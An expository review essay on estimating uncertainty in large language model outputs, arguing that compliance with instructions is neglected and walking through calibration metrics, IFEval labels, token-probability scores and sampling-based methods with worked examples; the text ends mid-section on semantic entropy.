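# Estimating uncertainty in large language models, and the neglect of instruction following

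## What an uncertainty estimate measures and how it is scored

Uncertainty estimation for large language models means assigning a number to a model's output for how likely that output is to fail. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Its wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones, so a usable number would let people decide which outputs to accept and which to check. Researchers derive these numbers from the probabilities a model gives to words, its repeated answers to one prompt, its stated confidence, and its internal activations. They have worked mostly on questions of fact, but people also give models instructions, such as to stay under 200 words, avoid a topic, or reply in French. A response can break an instruction without containing a false statement.

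*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a user asks for a brief summary of the solar system that does not mention any planet by name. One response describes a star with various bodies around it, including Earth and Mars. It is accurate and informative but breaks the instruction. Another response, "Objects in space around a star", follows the instruction but is hardly a summary.

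How much uncertainty a response should get depends on the failure in question, which might be a false statement, a broken constraint or an unfinished task. For the response that mentions Earth and Mars, uncertainty should be very low if the failure is a false statement and high if it is breaking the ban on planet names. A constraint is one checkable requirement in an instruction, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. Compliance means that a response meets its constraints, whatever its accuracy or quality. Task quality is how well the response does the underlying task, apart from the constraints.

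Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same point formally in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They write the criterion as a "correctness function" $f(s|x)$, which determines whether a response $s$ to a prompt $x$ is good, and they warn that the choice of function strongly affects an experiment's conclusions. An uncertainty estimate is therefore a number meant to show how likely an output is to fail a stated criterion, and confidence is the estimated chance that the output meets it.

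### Where the variation comes from

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses, and some may follow the instructions while others do not. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability that the model would write exactly that response. This differs from the probability that the response meets a criterion, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from using one in place of the other.

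Liu and colleagues also distinguish measures that apply to a prompt from measures that apply to a single response. This distinction matters for the solar-system prompt, where a model may have high uncertainty about the wording because it spreads its probability over thousands of different summaries, even if nearly all of them avoid planet names.

Such variation is called aleatoric or epistemic, depending on its source. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to the Greek for knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task or the data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) gives the example of creative storytelling, where one prompt has many equally valid continuations. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when someone asks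 about a specialised technical matter or about events after its training, and more data can in principle reduce it. The two are easy to confuse when judging only from a model's outputs. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model can have learned an answer and still phrase it in several ways.

For a set of separately trained models there is a standard way to split the total. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give it in terms of entropy $H$, a measure of spread that is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome and one bit when it divides evenly between two:

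$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + \mathrm{MI}$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, the mutual information, is the epistemic part. Suppose two models each give yes and no equal probability. The total uncertainty and the average of the models' entropies are both one bit, so the epistemic part is zero. Now suppose one model gives yes probability 1 and the other gives no probability 1. The average prediction is still an even split, so the total is still one bit, but each model's entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

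Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data, so it is less firm than the arithmetic built on it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters* gives the example of a coin toss, whose uncertainty counts as aleatoric until someone knows the coin's full physical state, and then counts as epistemic.

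Violated constraints don't fit this scheme well. A model that writes 300 words under a limit of 200 has the facts it needs, because the limit is in the prompt. Access to outside documents, which Liu and colleagues list among the remedies for epistemic uncertainty, would not help it count. The failure can still be called epistemic in the wider sense that more training would reduce it, but the model's answers may not vary as they usually do when a model doesn't know a fact. Ambiguity applies more easily to instructions. For example, whether a summary that mentions Pluto violates a ban on planet names depends on what the user counts as a planet, which no amount of training can settle.

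### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed success. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. For a general criterion $f$, calibration means that $f(s|x)$ averages $c$ across all responses with confidence $c$. When the criterion is compliance, $f$ is 1 for a response that meets its constraints and 0 otherwise.

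Real data never supply enough responses at each exact value of $c$, so the common measure groups them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ responses into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between the success rate and the mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of responses in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

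The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

If a response has a true chance $q$ of complying and the model reports $c$, the expected penalty is $(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $c=q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, since misreporting cannot lower the expected penalty. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the score rewards both calibration and sharpness, which means confidence closer to 0 or 1 when the evidence allows.

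Ranking ability is a separate matter. It concerns whether successes get higher confidence than failures, whatever the numbers themselves are. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one lowers an acceptance threshold step by step and plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted. The area equals a plain probability, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes as

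$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(C^{+}>C^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+}=C^{-})$$

where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen success and $C^{-}$ that of a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The half credit for ties matters for language models, which often repeat the same round number when someone asks how confident they are. The version in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) leaves it out, so by the formula as printed a model that attached 0.9 to every answer would score 0 and not 0.5.

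Take five responses. Three comply, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two break a constraint, with 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a compliant response with a violation. The compliant one has the higher confidence in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Mean confidence is 0.7 and the compliance rate is 60%, which in a single bin makes an ECE of 0.1. The Brier score is 0.19. Changing the confidence values while leaving the responses alone shows how far the measures can come apart:

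| Confidence values | AUROC | ECE, one bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5/6 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| All five halved | 5/6 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 for every response | 1/2 | 0 | 0.24 |

The values in the last row are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish good responses from bad ones. ECE also depends on the bins. With ten equal-width bins, each of the five responses falls in its own bin, and the ECE of the original values rises from 0.10 to 0.38. Five responses are far too few for a real test, but the sensitivity that Gillis and Trappenberg note in ECE does not disappear with larger samples.

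Researchers disagree about whether to report ranking or calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers correctly. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) objects that an autonomous system has to take the number at face value, and that AUROC doesn't change under any rescaling that preserves the order. Each position is right for some uses. A team that reviews the least confident tenth of its outputs needs only the ranking, but a rule such as "send the message if the chance of a violation is under 5%" works only if the estimated probability is accurate. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this invariance and recommends reporting the two properties separately, which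 seems sensible.

Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was overconfident, while a much smaller network from 1998 was well calibrated. A one-parameter correction, fitted on held-out examples, often removed most of the problem. Size alone is probably not the cause, since *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) later found families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. This kind of correction rescales the scores without changing their order, so it cannot move a violation from above a compliant response to below it. A method with an AUROC near 0.5 therefore needs better information.

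AUROC is useful for comparing models that differ in skill. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that AUROC's values for chance and perfect discrimination do not change with the ratio of successes to failures, so a model that usually complies can be compared with one that seldom does. For the same reason, AUROC does not show how many violations a user will encounter, which depends on the failure rate and the user's threshold as well as the ranking.

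### Acting on the number

In selective answering, a system responds only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that fail. With the five responses above, a threshold of 0.75 keeps two, both compliant, for 40% coverage and 0% risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 also keeps the violation with confidence 0.7, which raises coverage to 60% and risk to one in three. Answering every case gives a risk of 40%. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, and a better ranking of responses by confidence lowers the curve.

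Abstaining is often too blunt, so a system can instead pass doubtful cases to a person. Heo and colleagues imagine a model for psychological counselling that must avoid topics likely to cause trauma. If the uncertainty score for a response is high, a person could review it before the client reads it. A system can also try again. Liu and colleagues describe a method that monitors token probabilities as the model reasons and returns to an earlier, more reliable point when uncertainty rises.

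Naming the type of failure first is useful in practice because the remedy depends on it. The operator can check a doubtful fact against a source or ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, while a response that breaks a word limit may need only another draft. Retrying looks more promising for constraints than for facts, since a model that has learned a wrong date will probably repeat it, but one that exceeded a limit once may not do so again. If a single score mixes these failures, the operator has to guess which remedy to use.

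### IFEval and the labels for compliance

Every score above needs a label of success or failure for each response. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that automates this labelling for compliance with instructions. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of "verifiable instruction", IFEval's term for a constraint that a simple program can check. The types include a minimum or maximum number of words, a required or forbidden keyword, a set number of bullet points, a reply entirely in lower case, a reply without commas and a fixed closing phrase. Each type has a checker that decides by fixed rules whether a response meets the constraint.

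To build the set, the team appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base prompt such as a request for an essay. Random choice produces illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove them. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts for variety, and edited the results by hand.

One IFEval prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with instructions to give the name, place and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response names John Gamgee, London and 1876. The checker only counts words, so the response would still pass if it named the wrong man. IFEval is useful here because its labels record compliance and not factual accuracy. Heo and colleagues used these labels as the ground truth to test uncertainty methods, most of which ranked responses little better than chance.

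Even simple rule-based checks make mistakes. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, an exact text match fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict score and a loose one. The loose score checks eight versions of the response, one for each combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and accepts the response if any version passes. This accepts the email, but it can also accept a response that breaks its instruction, such as one slightly over its word limit that passes once the first line is removed.

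The unit of success also needs fixing. GPT-4, in responses the team collected in November 2023, met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts on the strict measure, and met 83.6% of the constraints counted singly. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, write the two measures for a single response as a product and an average. With $I_i$ equal to 1 when the response meets constraint $i$ of $n$, and 0 otherwise,

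$$\text{all met}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i,\qquad \text{share met}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i$$

If a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of three constraints, it has only a 73% chance of meeting all three. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore right for each constraint but much too high for the whole response.

Zhang and colleagues divide an instruction into a task description and a set of constraints, which they class as hard or soft depending on how they can be verified. Code checks hard constraints, such as length and format. A judge model, which is a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion, checks soft constraints, such as style or coherence. Benchmarks also differ in which of these methods they use. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), the newer and harder IFBench extends the programmatic approach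 to 58 types of constraint, while FollowBench, which includes constraints on style and situation, uses strong language models as evaluators.

If a program can check a constraint, such as a word limit, a company can run the checker on every response and needs no uncertainty estimate. Estimates would be most useful for constraints like "write with a funny tone", where, as Zhou and colleagues remark, the standard is far from clear. Checkable constraints serve as a stand-in for these in tests, but a method that works on one kind may not work on the other.

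When uncertainty estimates are tested directly on constraints that a judge checks, the judge's errors affect the score. In the five-response example, suppose the judge wrongly passes the violation that has confidence 0.7. AUROC rises from 5/6 to 1. If the judge instead wrongly fails the compliant response that has confidence 0.9, AUROC drops to 0.5, the value for guessing. The responses and their confidence values are the same in both cases.

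## Estimates from token probabilities

A model computes a probability for every token as it writes, and the uncertainty estimates that need the least computation reuse these probabilities. They require only one response and no further queries to the model. They measure how expected the text was, given the prompt, and differ in how they combine the token probabilities into one score.

### Four scores and the access they need

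Let a response $s$ to a prompt $x$ have $L$ tokens, and let $p_l$ be the probability that the model gave to token $l$ after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sequence probability is the product of these values:

$$P(s|x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}p_l$$

The product shrinks with every token, so researchers often take logarithms and divide by the number of tokens. The result is the length-normalised log-likelihood $\ell$, and perplexity is the exponential of its negative:

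$$\ell(s)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p_l,\qquad \mathrm{PPL}(s)=e^{-\ell(s)}$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean more uncertainty. Perplexity and length-normalised log-likelihood always rank responses in the same order, so AUROC is the same for both.

Mean token entropy also counts the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. With $V$ as the full vocabulary and $P_l(v)$ as the probability of token $v$ at position $l$, it is

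$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}H_l,\qquad H_l=-\sum_{v\in V}P_l(v)\log P_l(v)$$

Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. The entropy at that position is one bit if a single alternative has the remaining probability, and about six bits if the remainder is spread evenly over a thousand alternatives. Perplexity is the same in both cases because it depends only on the chosen token's probability.

Sequence probability and perplexity require only the probability of each generated token, which some commercial services return. Mean token entropy requires the full probability distribution at every position. This usually means running the model oneself, although the entropy can be approximated if a service returns the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. *The Origins of Stochasticity* classes all of these scores as "white-box", meaning that they need information from inside the model, and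 as requiring little computation. They cannot be calculated when a service returns only text, so *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexity for an open model but not for GPT-4o.

### The effect of length

A response of 20 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a sequence probability of about 0.12 and a perplexity of 1.11. A response of 60 tokens with probability 0.95 each has a sequence probability of about 0.046 and a perplexity of 1.05. The short response therefore looks safer by sequence probability, and the long one by perplexity. The calculations don't show which order is right. Sequence probability makes sense if every token is a separate chance to make a mistake, because longer responses then carry more risk. If the first few words settle the answer and the rest add detail, it penalises length for no good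 reason.

*MARS* (2024) also notes that a length-normalised score does not correspond to an actual probability distribution. If a model can write only four responses, each two tokens long and each with probability 1/4, the normalised score of each is the square root of 1/4, or 1/2, and the four scores add up to 2 rather than 1. A normalised score of 0.95 may be useful for ranking, but it should not be read as a 95% probability.

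Normalising usually helps in practice. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) compared normalised and unnormalised scores from ensembles of translation and speech-recognition models, and found that normalising improved performance in all but one case, where unnormalised scores worked much better. This was probably because the models were copying tokens, and a long sentence has more chances for one copy to fail. The models' predictions differ greatly at that token, but averaging over the sentence hides the difference. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) adds that normalising can introduce its own bias.

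Length can also distort the test. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that AUROC rankings become skewed when the same factor biases both the uncertainty score and the measure of correctness. They found that length had this effect when they tested seven measures of correctness with eight uncertainty methods, four models and four datasets. For example, a measure that compares wording with a short reference answer may give long answers low scores even when they are right. Sequence probability also tends to be lower for long answers, so it looks like a better predictor of correctness than it is. Judge models had the least length bias of the correctness measures tested.

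Some instructions set a limit on the response's length. If the limit is 200 words, long responses fail more often, so sequence probability, which tends to fall with length, could rank responses well while carrying no other information about compliance. If the instruction instead requires at least 400 words, the same score would tend to rank responses that are too short above those that comply. A method's AUROC can therefore depend on a benchmark's mix of upper and lower limits. Heo and colleagues measured a length bias in IFEval responses.

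### Wording and decisive tokens

A response's likelihood mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on the right answer, spread evenly over ten phrasings, and 10% on a wrong answer that it always phrases the same way. Each right response has a sequence probability of 0.09 and the wrong one has 0.10, so the wrong response gets the highest confidence. Dividing by length doesn't fix this, since the phrasings can all be equally long. One remedy is to sample several answers and group them by meaning.

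Averages have a different weakness. One decisive token can have little effect on the result when the many others are easy to predict. Suppose a user asks for a reply in French. The model gives an English opening word a probability of only 0.1, but sampling picks it, and the model continues in English with 99 more tokens at 0.99 each. The perplexity is 1.034. A correct French reply of 100 tokens at 0.96 each has a perplexity of 1.042, so the English reply ranks as more certain. All the doubt about the language was in the first token, which has only a hundredth of the weight in the average.

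Several methods are designed to give more weight to the tokens that matter. MARS, for example, weights each token by its contribution to the meaning of the response. This suits a question about a date or a name, but seems less suited to an instruction to avoid commas, because a comma adds little to the meaning of a sentence and would probably get a low weight.

### Counting divergent tokens

UQAC works back from a final answer through the model's attention weights to find relevant tokens in its reasoning, then multiplies their probabilities. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether those probabilities matter at all. They kept the same tokens but replaced each probability with the average for that piece of reasoning, or with one constant for all of a model's responses on a dataset. Calibration generally improved. With a constant, the score depends only on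 how many tokens UQAC selects, which suggested that a count might work by itself.

Their own method counts the tokens at which two models strongly disagree. The main model writes a solution, and a smaller model from the same family then reads the same text and computes its own distribution for each next token. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ at one position, the disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

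$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(P)-\tfrac12H(Q)$$

This is the epistemic part of the entropy split described earlier, applied to two models and a single token. In bits, it ranges from 0, when the models agree completely, to 1, when their predictions do not overlap. A token counts as divergent if the value exceeds a threshold, which the team set for each model family using 100 training problems: 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma3.

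The simpler version of the method computes confidence from only the number of divergent tokens, $m$. Confidence is 0.95 with no divergent tokens, falls by 0.09 for each one, and stays at 0.05 for ten or more. The other version raises the mean token probability to the power $m+4$. If the mean is 0.95, confidence is 0.81 with no divergent tokens and 0.49 with ten.

Li and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of mathematics problems. The average ECE was 13.0 percentage points for the simple count and 13.2 for the combined version, compared with 32.7 to 42.4 for standard scores computed over the whole text. The average AUROC was 0.753 for the count and 0.808 for the combined version, compared with 0.727 to 0.738 for the standard scores. Rescaling can often repair calibration, so the improvement in ranking, measured by AUROC, matters more, and it is small for the count alone.

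The ECE figures also depend on how the team sampled the problems. Qwen2.5-14B solved 80% of the problems in one set, so overconfidence alone could give an ECE of at most 20 points on the full set, but the reported figure for mean token probability is 44.9. The team scored repeated subsamples, which must have contained a larger share of wrong answers than the full set. The comparison between methods may still hold, but the calibration errors would be different on the original mix of problems.

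The method can also work without probabilities from the main model, by having two small open models read its text and counting where they disagree. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this gave an average ECE of 13.7 to 16.3 points, compared with 32.1 to 40.2 for the model's stated confidence. But ranking often got worse. On one set of competition problems, AUROC fell from 0.855 for the stated confidence to 0.671 for the simple count. Combining the two gave an AUROC of 0.858 on that set and reduced ECE from 40.8 points to 6.3.

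All of these tests used mathematics, where a disagreement with a second model often marks a doubtful step. When the prompt sets a constraint, a disagreement could instead be a sign of compliance. For example, if the larger model follows a ban on commas and the smaller one tends to break it, they will disagree where the larger model complies, and each of these disagreements would lower the confidence.

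### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The plain scores have a mixed record on factual and mathematical questions. Nan and colleagues measured perplexity for Llama3-8B-Instruct on three datasets. The AUROC was 0.694 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 0.652 on the harder MATH set, and 0.520, close to guessing, on Natural Questions (factual questions). The ECE was only 0.056 on GSM8K but 0.548 on Natural Questions, so a threshold that works on one dataset could fail badly on another.

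In *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods on familiar and unfamiliar questions, using one model, Llama-2-7b-chat. The familiar questions were about short stories (from CoQA) and where people in a passage are (from bAbIQA). The unfamiliar questions, from ALCUNA, were about invented entities that cannot have appeared in the training data.

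The evaluation used the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much discarding the most uncertain answers first improves the average quality of the rest. A value of 1 means the answers were discarded in the best possible order, 0 means the order was no better than random, and a negative value means it was worse. Answer quality was scored using text-overlap measures, two judge models and student raters.

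Wang and colleagues conclude that token-probability methods suit familiar data, while density methods and P(True) do better on unfamiliar data. Density methods measure how far a response's internal representation lies from the centre of a reference set, and P(True) is the probability a model gives to the option saying that a proposed answer is correct. But this conclusion rests mostly on ratings from one judge model, Gemma. The results on ALCUNA look quite different with the students' ratings of 600 answers:

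| Method | Ratio with Gemma's ratings | Ratio with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | −0.368 | 0.512 |
| Perplexity | −0.103 | 0.658 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.131 | 0.711 |
| Mahalanobis distance (a density method) | 0.414 | 0.334 |
| P(True) | −0.032 | 0.334 |

On unfamiliar data, mean token entropy is the best of all twelve methods by human ratings but worse than random by Gemma's. Its rank also varies among the familiar datasets. By Gemma's ratings, it came first on CoQA and eleventh on bAbIQA. The study is therefore better evidence that rankings of methods depend on the dataset and the judge than it is for any rule about familiar and unfamiliar questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a much larger comparison of 21 methods on five models, also found that results vary with the type of task and with whether the model reasons before it answers.

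One answer in the study shows that these tests did not measure compliance with instructions. The CoQA prompt told the model to output only the answer. For a question whose reference answer was "ten feet high", the model wrote a full sentence about flower arrangements that were ten feet high, and the judge model scored it 0.990 out of 1. P(True) indicated high uncertainty about this response, which Wang and colleagues present as a failure of P(True). It was a failure as an estimate of factual accuracy, but high uncertainty would have been defensible as an estimate of compliance with the prompt.

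### What tuning does to calibration

People usually give instructions to models that have been trained further after their original training on text. Instruction tuning trains a model on example instructions and responses. Preference tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it towards responses that people or other models prefer. Early studies found that preference tuning harms calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites work from 2022 and 2023 for the explanation that RLHF "collapses" the distribution of outputs, so the model puts too much probability on a few of them.

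The training objectives may explain why. In the original training, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the next token. If token A follows 70% of the time and token B 30%, the expected penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule. If a tuning procedure instead rewards A 70% of the time and B 30%, a model that writes A with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$, which is largest at $p=1$. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits this pressure but doesn't remove it.

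*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this account with three versions of Mistral-7B. Judged on the meaning of answers rather than single tokens, the original version and a version tuned only on example responses were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Preference tuning is probably not the only cause, though. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared how faithfully three original models and their tuned versions sampled from target distributions. The tuned version was further from the target in every family, including a Mistral model whose public description mentions no RLHF. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the average gaps were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34. Further training on text without instructions did not have this effect in the one case tested.

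The chat format may contribute too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that tuned models often begin responses with words such as "Sure" or "Certainly", and that earlier work found that their first-token probabilities were a poor guide to accuracy.

A comparison from 2026 complicates the picture. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave models 500 requests to a voice assistant and asked them to choose one of 60 labels, such as one for setting an alarm. Confidence was the sequence probability of the label that the model wrote. In eight pairs of original and instruction-tuned models, calibration got worse in five and better in three:

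| Model | ECE, original | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.171 | 0.249 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |

Model size does not explain the split, since a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model got worse and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved. These results come from one dataset, and longer labels get lower confidence for the reason given above. A low ECE also does not mean that a model is good. The best-calibrated model in the study had an ECE of 0.032 because it was right 3% of the time and rarely confident.

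Ganesh and colleagues also did not separate failures to follow instructions from wrong classifications. The prompt told models to reply with the label only, and a reply in any other form counted as a wrong classification. One tuned model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, was right only 6.4% of the time but had an ECE of 0.768, so it was usually very confident in what it wrote. Some of its errors may have been failures to follow the format instruction, but the published scores don't show how many.

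*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still states as a general rule that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration. The eight pairs suggest that this is too broad for instruction tuning, although the evidence that preference tuning hurts calibration is stronger. A developer who wants to use token probabilities as confidence would have to test the particular model on the criterion that matters.

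### Where the method breaks on constraints

Of the studies mentioned so far in this section, only Heo and colleagues' study tested whether token probabilities can detect a broken constraint. The reasons given next for expecting problems are based on how the scores work, not on experimental results.

Suppose a user asks for text without punctuation, and the model obeys in a 60-token response. At five places where a comma or full stop would normally come, the token it wrote instead had a probability of only 0.3. Every other token had a probability of 0.95, so the perplexity is 1.16. A response of the same length with ordinary punctuation, at 0.95 for every token, has a perplexity of 1.05 and is about 320 times as probable. Perplexity and sequence probability both indicate more confidence in the response that breaks the instruction, because it reads like most of the text the model learned from.

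Token probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including the instruction. A model that follows instructions perfectly would therefore give punctuation almost no probability here, and the compliant response would be the probable one. But nobody needs an uncertainty estimate for a model that always complies. The estimate has to work when the instruction has shifted the probabilities only part of the way, and in that case habit and the instruction have opposite effects on the score.

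Violations of other constraints are even harder to detect from token probabilities. When a model omits a required closing phrase, the text ends too early but contains no improbable token. A 300-word response to a request for 200 words may also contain no unlikely word. The relevant number is the probability of stopping near word 200, and averaging over the whole response obscures it.

The model's distributions may still contain useful information that the standard scores discard. In the punctuation example, the model had a 30% chance of avoiding punctuation at each of five places, so its chance of avoiding it at all five was about 0.24%. Unlike perplexity, that figure estimates compliance directly. But computing it requires a list of the forbidden tokens, and anyone with such a list can check the finished text instead. No such list exists for an instruction such as "write with a funny tone".

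## Estimates from repeated samples

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to give a model the same prompt several times and measure how much its responses differ. This needs only the text of the responses, so it works with services that return no probabilities. It can also separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its wording, which token probabilities combine, but this requires a way to tell when two responses give the same answer. The methods differ mainly in how they do this.

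### Voting and the assumption behind it

The simplest method compares final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for arithmetic and commonsense questions. The model writes several chains of reasoning, and the method ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent answer. Its main purpose was to raise accuracy, but the size of the majority also serves as a confidence score. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) uses it this way for models that return no token probabilities. With $K$ samples, where $a_k$ is the answer in sample $k$ and $\hat a$ is the majority answer, confidence is the share of samples that match:

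$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k=\hat a]$$

If four samples out of five answer 12 and one answers 15, the vote returns 12 with a confidence of 0.8.

Estimates from repeated samples treat agreement between responses as a sign of correctness. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, call this assumption the consistency hypothesis and tested it on eight datasets for question answering, summarisation and the translation of questions into database queries. For each prompt, they sampled many responses and gave every pair a similarity between 0 and 1. One version of the hypothesis, "Sim-Correct", holds if correct responses are more similar to each other than to incorrect ones. "Sim-Separate" holds if correct responses are more similar to each other than incorrect responses are to each other. "Sim-Any"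 holds if a correct response is more similar to all the other responses, right or wrong, than an incorrect one is.

They found that the hypothesis often held on these datasets. They consider Sim-Any the most useful version because a response's average similarity to the others can serve directly as its confidence, without any labels.

The hypothesis is plausible when a question has few correct answers and many possible wrong ones. If the answer is one city and a wrong guess could be any of hundreds, two matching samples are probably both right. The hypothesis fails when the model often repeats the same wrong answer, or when a correct response can take many forms. None of the eight datasets scored responses on whether they followed instructions.

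### Checking one sentence against other samples

A biography or an essay has no final answer to count, so *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares each sentence of a response with further samples from the same prompt. The model writes the main response at a temperature of 0, then 20 more at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the model keeps to its most probable tokens, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities unchanged.

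In one variant, a language model reads a sentence and one of the samples and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. With $x_i^n$ equal to 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply, the score for sentence $i$ over $N$ samples is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}x_i^n$$

If 15 of the 20 samples support a sentence, it scores 0.25, and a higher score means the sentence is more likely to be false. Another variant averages the probability of a contradiction given by a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The remaining variants measure the similarity of sentences, compare answers to automatically generated questions, or fit a simple word-sequence model to the samples.

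Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, and annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences. About 73% contained some inaccuracy. Average token probability scored 83.2 for detecting the inaccurate sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores 73.0. Methods that compared the sentences with samples scored considerably higher.

### Semantic entropy

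Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a way to group whole answers by meaning. The language model samples several answers to a question, and a natural language inference model compares them in pairs, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The inference model reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" by itself does not entail "The capital of France is Paris". When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, the inference model's decisions were right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

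The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over these meanings:

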